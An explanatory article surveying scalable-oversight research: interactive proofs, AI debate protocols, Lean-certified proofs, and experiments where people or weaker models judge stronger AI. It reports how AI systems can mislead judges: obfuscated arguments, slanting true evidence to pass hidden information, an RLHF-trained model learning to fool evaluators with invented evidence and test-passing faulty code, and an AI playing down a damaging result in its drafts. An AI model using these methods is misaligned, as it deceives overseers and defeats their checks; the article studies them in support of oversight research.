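Computer scientists have studied such protocols, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. Suppose a color-blind judge has two balls that look identical to her, and an AI system with a camera claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colors differ, the system can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a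 row is about one in a thousand.

The judge gets good evidence about colors they can't see, without trusting the system or knowing how it works. A good protocol is complete, meaning an honest system can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning no system, however capable, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

The same idea works for computation. Suppose a system multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and reports the product C. Recomputing C the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the judge picks a random list r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about three million multiplications, and if C contains any wrong number, the two results differ at least half the time.

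In theory, interactive proofs can settle very hard questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites the theorem IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. According to the theorem, a sufficiently powerful system can convince a fast judge of the right answer to any of these problems. But the proof relies on turning the problem into algebra, which nobody can do for a question like whether a research plan is sensible.

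### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a protocol for questions that call for human judgment. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner by deciding which system gave the most true and useful information.

In a debate about where to go on vacation, one AI system, Alice, might answer Alaska and another, Bob, might answer Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument, leaving out beaches and weather, until it reaches a point the judge can settle. This assumes that each system picked its strongest objection.

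Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half with the false count.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two parts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
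| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. The judge has done six additions and tested one number. For a range of a trillion numbers, the debate would need only about 40 splits. If Alice had started with the true count, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

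Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with perfect play and enough rounds can give the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. A judge who only checks a proposed answer can settle problems in NP, and each further round of objection and reply lets the judge settle more.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good argument, and that the judge is a fast algorithm that makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore call the theorem an analogy. Whether debate works with people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiments.

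In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras relaxed the assumption about computing power. In their protocols, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

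### Flaws that neither side can find

Splitting a claim into parts can also help a dishonest debater. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which.

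Bob can only guess which range to choose, and Alice then splits it into ten more. After six rounds, Bob has a one in a million chance of having picked the range containing the false claim every time. Alice may not know where the flaw is either. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it came up in experiments with debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

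1. Alice splits the claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim, and a person judges the last one.

In each round, Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate is, but only if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. Bob can give each of the ten claims about the ranges a 10 percent chance of being false and insist that they can't all be true. He is then off by only 10 percentage points on the nine true claims, so Alice earns very little from them. To earn much more, she would have to pick the false claim, which would require knowing roughly where the factor is.

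But Bob can also use doubt against an honest Alice. If a correct argument has 100 steps that must all hold, Bob can allow each step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the doubts are independent, the conclusion then has only a 37 percent chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest Alice can win to stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. When a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but the stability requirement rules out most mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

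The guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over many questions. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a simpler protocol whose guarantee covers each individual question. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some method, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 are listed wrongly. Bob then has at least about a 26 percent chance of exposing the lie by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single mistake would overturn the claim, and Bob wins by pointing that out.

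The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of splitting. If the chance is one in four at each level, a debate with three levels exposes a false claim at least one time in 64, and 300 such debates would expose it about 99 percent of the time. Checking every claim three levels down, by contrast, could mean reading nearly a million papers. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on these problems unless it uses some knowledge of how people judge.

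### When the judge makes mistakes

These theories treat the human's verdict on the last small claim as correct by definition, but people misread tables and lose concentration. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what a person can still conclude when some of their own checks are wrong.

In the paper's main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the records. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after a set number of passes.

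Checking items at random works poorly when errors are rare. If one of 50 requirements fails, each draw misses it 98 percent of the time. The organizer would need 149 passing draws to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent, so checking all 50 would be quicker. Freivalds' check is much stronger because a single wrong number in the product makes at least half of the possible tests fail.

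Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

**1 − c(1 − q)**

If q is 50 percent and c is 80 percent, a false claim can pass up to 60 percent of the time. Botched checks can also fail a true claim. The table shows the results if this happens 10 percent of the time, the checks are independent, and the judge accepts a claim only when all of them pass.

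| Checks required | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 27% |
| 5 | 8% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 65% |

Requiring a claim to pass all ten checks stops nearly every false claim but also rejects about two thirds of the true ones, so a judge would get little use out of a system that was usually right. The judge could instead tolerate a few failures. If the judge does 20 checks and accepts a claim that passes at least 16, about 5 percent of false claims get through and about 4 percent of true ones are rejected. But people tire, and this takes twice as many checks.

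Splitting the work into small checks can still be better than doing one big check. Zhang and colleagues compared multiplying two tables by hand with running five Freivalds checks, given the same total effort. A person who multiplied directly could accept up to 6.2 percent of false results, which is above the 5 percent target. With the five checks, the limit was 3.3 percent, and at least 91 percent of true results would pass. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet the target too. Nobody has yet measured these error rates in people who use the protocol.

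The figures in the table also depend on the checks failing independently. Repeating a check doesn't help against an error that the judge never notices, just as it doesn't help when AI checkers share a false belief. If that is why 60 percent of false claims pass one check, the same 60 percent will pass ten checks.

Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't require independence, but they do require the limit on false passes to hold for every false claim and after any earlier exchange. A judge with a blind spot can't meet that condition, however good their average is, and most AI judges probably can't either. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models favor answers because of their length or position, or because the models wrote them, and a system under review could exploit such a preference in every round. Drawing requirements from a fixed list avoids part of the problem, because the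 system can't influence which one comes up.

### True evidence, chosen to mislead

A judge may reach the right verdict from true evidence and still come away with a false impression of something else. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge design is safe. The design is safe, and the system that defends it wins honestly. But it could have won with many different facts, and it picks those that make one steel supplier look especially reliable. The judge approves the design and also comes to favor that supplier, even though nobody debated the supplier's reliability.

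*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes this freedom to select, frame and order true claims. In the paper's mathematical model of a debate, one system slants each report slightly to convey information about a separate question. The slant is too small to change who wins, but the information can build up in proportion to the number of rounds.

One proposed defense is for the opposing system to also look for a consistent slant across several rounds, which would make a persistent bias harder to hide. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy studied. The result shows that the rules of debate allow such behavior, not that any AI system has tried it. It also applies to people, such as lawyers and advertisers. But a judge who relies on the same system every day would have more trouble noticing a slant than one who hears from it once.

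### What Lean settles and what it leaves

Mathematics allows the strongest kind of check. Lean, a programming language for proofs, requires the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument to be stated unambiguously. A program then tests whether each step follows from the ones before it, so the result doesn't depend on a reviewer's stamina or on how persuasive the writing is. Scientific American, reporting on another recent AI proof, writes that certification with Lean "all but guarantees its correctness."

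In November 2026 OpenAI used Lean to check an AI system's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges it takes to walk between its two most distant corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so this limit is three, and its opposite corners are exactly three edges apart.

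Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023), in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, later confirmed a counterexample of this kind by having the proof checker Coq compute its corners, edges and diameter. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was the weaker claim that the diameter is at most some polynomial in the two numbers, such as their product squared. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls leading an online group in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

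OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Nobody could check it by computing an example. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure that came from an AI model. Huiberts, who works on related problems, accepted the result without looking at the proof because it had a Lean certificate, which is a much better reason than a fluent explanation or a famous author.

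People still have to confirm that the formal theorem states the intended claim. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about another OpenAI result. Suppose somebody mistakenly wrote a theorem about polytopes with no more sides than dimensions. No such polytope exists, since even a triangle has three sides in two dimensions. Lean would therefore accept a valid proof of almost any statement about them, but the theorem would be worthless. To catch this mistake, a mathematician has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the thousands of steps in between.

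Readers also need to know how much of a paper the certificate covers. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on a question about four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many. Some results in OpenAI's public collection of AI-written papers have no formal proof, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues."

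Lean doesn't explain what a result means, either. Huiberts explains what the disproof means for the simplex method, a standard way to plan things like delivery routes and factory schedules. The method is usually described as walking from corner to corner of a polytope, and the disproof shows that a method that only does this can't always be fast. But real software uses shortcuts that the description leaves out, so Huiberts expects little practical effect. Kalai reports that Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar where experts, who already know that the theorem is true, can study the new results to learn why.

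With Lean, a person reads the definitions and the final statement, and the program checks the rest of the proof. A person checking a generated paragraph with citations can't divide the work this way. Judging whether a source supports a sentence takes careful reading, and claim checkers like VerifAI's aren't reliable enough to take that over.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of check. Debaters would have to prove their mathematical claims in Lean, and the prover-estimator protocol would handle the rest. This would suit work that separates neatly into calculations and judgments, but the serious errors may not be in the calculations. In the streetlight audit, a program could have confirmed the lamps' payback period for a given saving, but the clerk would not have learned from it that the town pays its power company a fixed charge.

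## Experiments in which people or weaker models judge stronger AI

No program can check a medical summary or a research plan the way Lean can check a mathematical proof. A person has to judge them, and that person may know less than the system that wrote them. Researchers study how well this judging works by setting tasks that are hard for the judge but that the researchers already know the answers to.

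### How to test a judge

A typical experiment uses questions about a long story. An adviser, either a person or an AI model, has the story and the judge doesn't. The judge hears the adviser's case, or a debate between two advisers, and picks an answer. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy alone, with this help, and with the whole story to read. If these are 60, 75 and 90 percent, the help has closed half of the gap:

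**(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5**

Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of this kind in 2021 and called them sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the judge's and an expert's. The expert supplies the right answers for scoring. Relying on an expert is the main weakness of the design, since scalable oversight is meant for work that no expert can score. If a protocol fails in these experiments, it will probably fail on harder work too, but success is weaker evidence that it will work there.

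### From a chat assistant to a debate

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest method, letting people chat with an unreliable model. With its help, participants answered difficult questions better than they or the model did alone. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that criticisms written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their own summaries were harder to criticize.

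Early experiments with debate were less successful. In two experiments by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, reading one or two rounds of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates between people worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023). Judges who hadn't read the story were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing a single adviser. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the judges' errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

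In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent without help. But the judges couldn't see the story, so the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting the right passages. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* by adding mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate still beat a single adviser, but on these problems it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

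In most of these studies, the researchers made the single adviser argue for a wrong answer half the time. If an adviser would otherwise be right 90 percent of the time, a judge who always believed it would also be right 90 percent of the time, but only 50 percent under the researchers' rule. The comparison with debate is therefore a good test of protection against a dishonest adviser, but it doesn't reliably show how debate compares with an adviser that is usually right.

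### What training on approval does to errors

Researchers in those experiments mostly used the judge's verdicts to evaluate a protocol. Companies also use people's verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model can earn better ratings by being right more often or by being wrong in ways the raters don't notice.

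In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answer to a reading question or a programming problem. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of its answers, although the answers weren't right more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

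Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but it learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. People with more time might have caught more of these errors, but most chatbot answers get less than three minutes of attention.

Other kinds of training have had better effects. Khan and colleagues selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness and found that judges became more accurate, probably because both sides improved and the truth is easier to argue for. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. According to Zhang and colleagues, people with limited time also found these solutions easier to check. The effect therefore depends heavily on what the training rewards. Wen and colleagues' model needed only a person's approval and had no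 opponent to expose its mistakes.

### A widening gap

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight deteriorates as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models of different strengths play four games, including a debate and a contest in which one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. They measured general ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven.

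The researchers then calculated what would happen if a chain of models bridged that 400-point gap, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Even with the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 52 percent of the time in the debate game and no more than 14 percent in the other three. The rates fell further with stronger systems.

These projections come from games that each define winning differently, so they don't show that debate is four times as safe as anything else. They do suggest that a chain of trusted models may be unreliable even when each step is small. If each of five steps independently worked 90 percent of the time, all five would work only 59 percent of the time.

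### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with a single adviser that was no longer handicapped. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic couldn't help just by revealing hidden text.

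The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule behind colored grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones. If 70 percent of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 70 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 41.

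| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Verdicts the judge verified, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

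The last column covers only correct verdicts, in samples the researchers reviewed. The first three judges improved, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. Their false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points, which is probably the safer estimate.

The last two judges gained nothing. Their critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges also stopped working through the problem once they had a critic's opinion to summarize. A judge's own skill at solving the problems didn't explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it improved a lot by testing the critic's objections. Zhang and colleagues also found that when one model questioned another about difficult science problems,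 the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

With only five pairs, other differences between the models could explain the pattern. For example, the three successful pairs were also the most capable. But developers can run the proposed test before relying on a critic, by measuring whether it finds more errors than the judge does and whether the judge still does its own checking after reading the critic's output.

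The experiment offers less support for debate as the theory describes it, with each exchange narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it. The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, and later replies changed almost no verdicts. Two rounds may be too few to narrow the dispute, but for now the evidence favors asking for one independent criticism, which also takes less work.

The successful judges also scored within three points of their critic, so they were mostly adopting its verdicts. That works well if the critic is honest. The experiment didn't reward any model for misleading the judge, so the results can't show how well the judge would protect against a critic that tried to.

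### Research proposals without an answer key

Nobody can check a research proposal by running tests on it, as they can with a program. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models could at least predict which proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety studies, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

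At first, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent among judgments they felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal appeared. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time.

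The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, the best of 19 models guessing independently would reach 60 percent nearly half the time. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

Some errors had little to do with the quality of the research. When the researchers swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its original question, even though the instructions told them not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, which is only about three pairs.

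A low score doesn't prove bad judgment, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model with better judgment than these ten researchers would also have disagreed with them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to reach a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, about six minutes each. The 77 percent figure also covers only the clearest cases, but an organization deciding what to fund has to choose between close ones too.

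Models do much better when they can see from experimental results whether they are on the right track. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable results. The models chose experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while another AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. This fits Wei's verifier's law, the idea that AI improves fastest where checking is easy. It also means AI could speed up measurable research well before anyone can trust it to decide which research matters.

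### Scientists who reviewed the reviewers

Journals and conferences have begun to use AI for peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each one was correct, whether it mattered, and whether it came with enough evidence.

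| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of its criticisms passed all three tests. The AI reviewers' limit of five criticisms per paper probably helped it, since human reviewers averaged about nine and often included small corrections. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 from GPT-5.2, so an author who wanted to find every serious problem would have learned more from the best human reviewer.

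The AI reviewers also made similar criticisms to each other. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21 percent of the possible pairs made the same point, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. The difference is partly because the human reviewers listed more criticisms, and longer lists produce many more pairs that can't match. By rough arithmetic, each AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human's, so the overlap between AI reviewers was still about three times as high.

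For an editor, the first AI reviewer is much more useful than the second and third. A single AI repeated about 27 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, almost the same share as another human would. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had made, and scientists judged 82 percent of these correct. But all three AI reviewers together made fewer than half of the human reviewers' points. The AI and human reviewers usually looked at the same parts of the paper but found different faults.

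The scientists' verdicts also have limits, because the scientists did not always agree with each other. When two of them assessed the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86 percent of the time, but on how much it mattered only 60 percent of the time. Experts judging the safety proposals also found it easier to agree on what was wrong than on what was important.

### Twice as much code to review

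In workplaces, the judge also has other work to do. Suppose a software firm has each developer use AI to submit twice as many code changes, but the share that the firm later reverts, or undoes, doesn't rise.

If reverts did not increase, that would be good news about the code, since many more broken changes would probably lead to more reverts. It would be weaker evidence that reviewers had kept up. A revert happens only if a fault causes trouble, somebody traces it to the change, and undoing the change is easier than writing a fix. A security hole may do no visible harm for years. AI could also have written better code while reviewers became less careful, and the two effects might have cancelled out.

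If a team goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 and still reverts 2 percent, it undoes 40 changes instead of 20, and the number of hidden faults may double too. To test its reviewers, a firm could insert harmless errors into some changes and count how many they catch, as researchers do with chatbot answers.

### Human checkpoints in AI research

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two workflows in which AI agents proposed research questions, planned analyses and wrote papers about four large datasets. In one, a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from effect, and the final paper, while fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics. In the other, the AI did everything and nobody could stop it.

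Three experts, who didn't know which version had produced each run, found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without these controls and 16 of 100 with them. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 of the runs without controls and 3 of those with them. The difference was greatest for a set of Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty, which few published studies have used.

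The title credits human attention, but the fixed code also contributed. A smaller experiment with 80 runs separated the two.

| | People approve each stage | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Each cell covers only 20 runs. With the rows combined, 13 of 40 runs failed with human approval and 21 of 40 failed without it, a difference that could still be due to chance. The fixed code has a slightly larger estimated effect, with 11 failures in 40 runs compared with 23 in 40 without it.

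The researchers also didn't count a run as a failure if a person refused to publish it. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research out of print, but someone who rejected everything would have no failures. In the main experiment, 35 percent of the controlled runs lacked a credible method for separating cause from effect, more than twice the share that counted as failures. Human refusals presumably account for much of the difference.

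One refusal to publish shows how the two controls can work together. The AI wanted to estimate whether rural health insurance in China reduced inflammation by comparing insured villagers with people in cities. The fixed code showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the insurance began. The AI played this down in its early drafts, but the person at the last checkpoint saw the result and declined to publish. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent at the checkpoints or what they looked at, so the study can't show how much attention is enough.

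### How checking citations compares

Someone who opens a chatbot's sources and someone who judges an AI research plan both have little time to find errors that are fluently written. But their situations differ in ways that affect which findings apply to both.

| | Reader with a cited answer | Judge in an oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to decide | Can accept the answer without thinking about it | Has to give a verdict, usually for pay |
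| Evidence | Can usually open the cited page | May have only the problem and the arguments |
| Opposition | Rarely has anyone looking for flaws | Often has a critic or a second debater |
| Source of errors | Mostly accidental | May come from a system trained to win approval |

One-sided help affected both people and weaker models. In the CSIRO experiment, people who read an AI's explanation caught far fewer errors than people who read passages from the source. Elasky and colleagues found that when a model argued for its own solution, weaker models were more likely to agree with it, whether or not the solution was right. Developers should therefore expect an AI's defense of its own work to raise approval more than accuracy.

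Both experiments also give a reason to let critics agree with the answers they review. When Si and colleagues had ChatGPT always argue both sides, readers rejected more true claims. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, critics objected only when they thought a solution was wrong, and judges didn't reject more correct solutions. The tasks and judges were different, which may also explain the different results, but an objection is more informative if the critic doesn't always make one.

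Courts already have something like this arrangement, because opposing lawyers gain by exposing a false citation. Most chatbot users have no such opponent, but they could ask a second system to look for a specific mistake and then check that point in the source themselves.

Oversight research also suggests that the advice to split an answer into single claims has a limit. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Some judges noticed invalid arguments, but verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. A step can look fine until the reader sees how the argument uses it. A reader who checks claims one at a time should therefore finish by rereading the whole answer.

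Detection rates from oversight experiments don't carry over to ordinary use, because judges in the experiments are assigned to look at every case. If a judge catches 70 percent of errors, an ordinary user with the same skill who checks one answer in twenty would catch 3.5 percent. The main problem for ordinary users is getting them to check at all, and few oversight experiments address it. The experiment with the gpt-oss judge is a partial exception. That judge mostly stopped checking after receiving a critic's input, much as people in the medical experiment opened fewer links when they saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning.

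Citation studies could overstate how well oversight would work, because nobody had trained the systems to get past those particular checkers. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and a judge catches 70 of them. If training then penalizes the system whenever the judge objects, it may stop making those 70 and keep making the other 30, none of which the judge catches. The outcome was worse in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the system became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Chatbot companies also train on people's ratings, so the difference from the citation studies is partly one of degree.

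Lateral reading doesn't carry over well either. It works because other people have already written about a website or a claim, which is rarely true of a new research result. A judge should still look up the sources that an AI's proposal cites, since a fabricated reference is as easy to find there as anywhere else. But even if the proposals in *TASTE* had had perfect citations, the researchers would still have disagreed about which study was worth doing.
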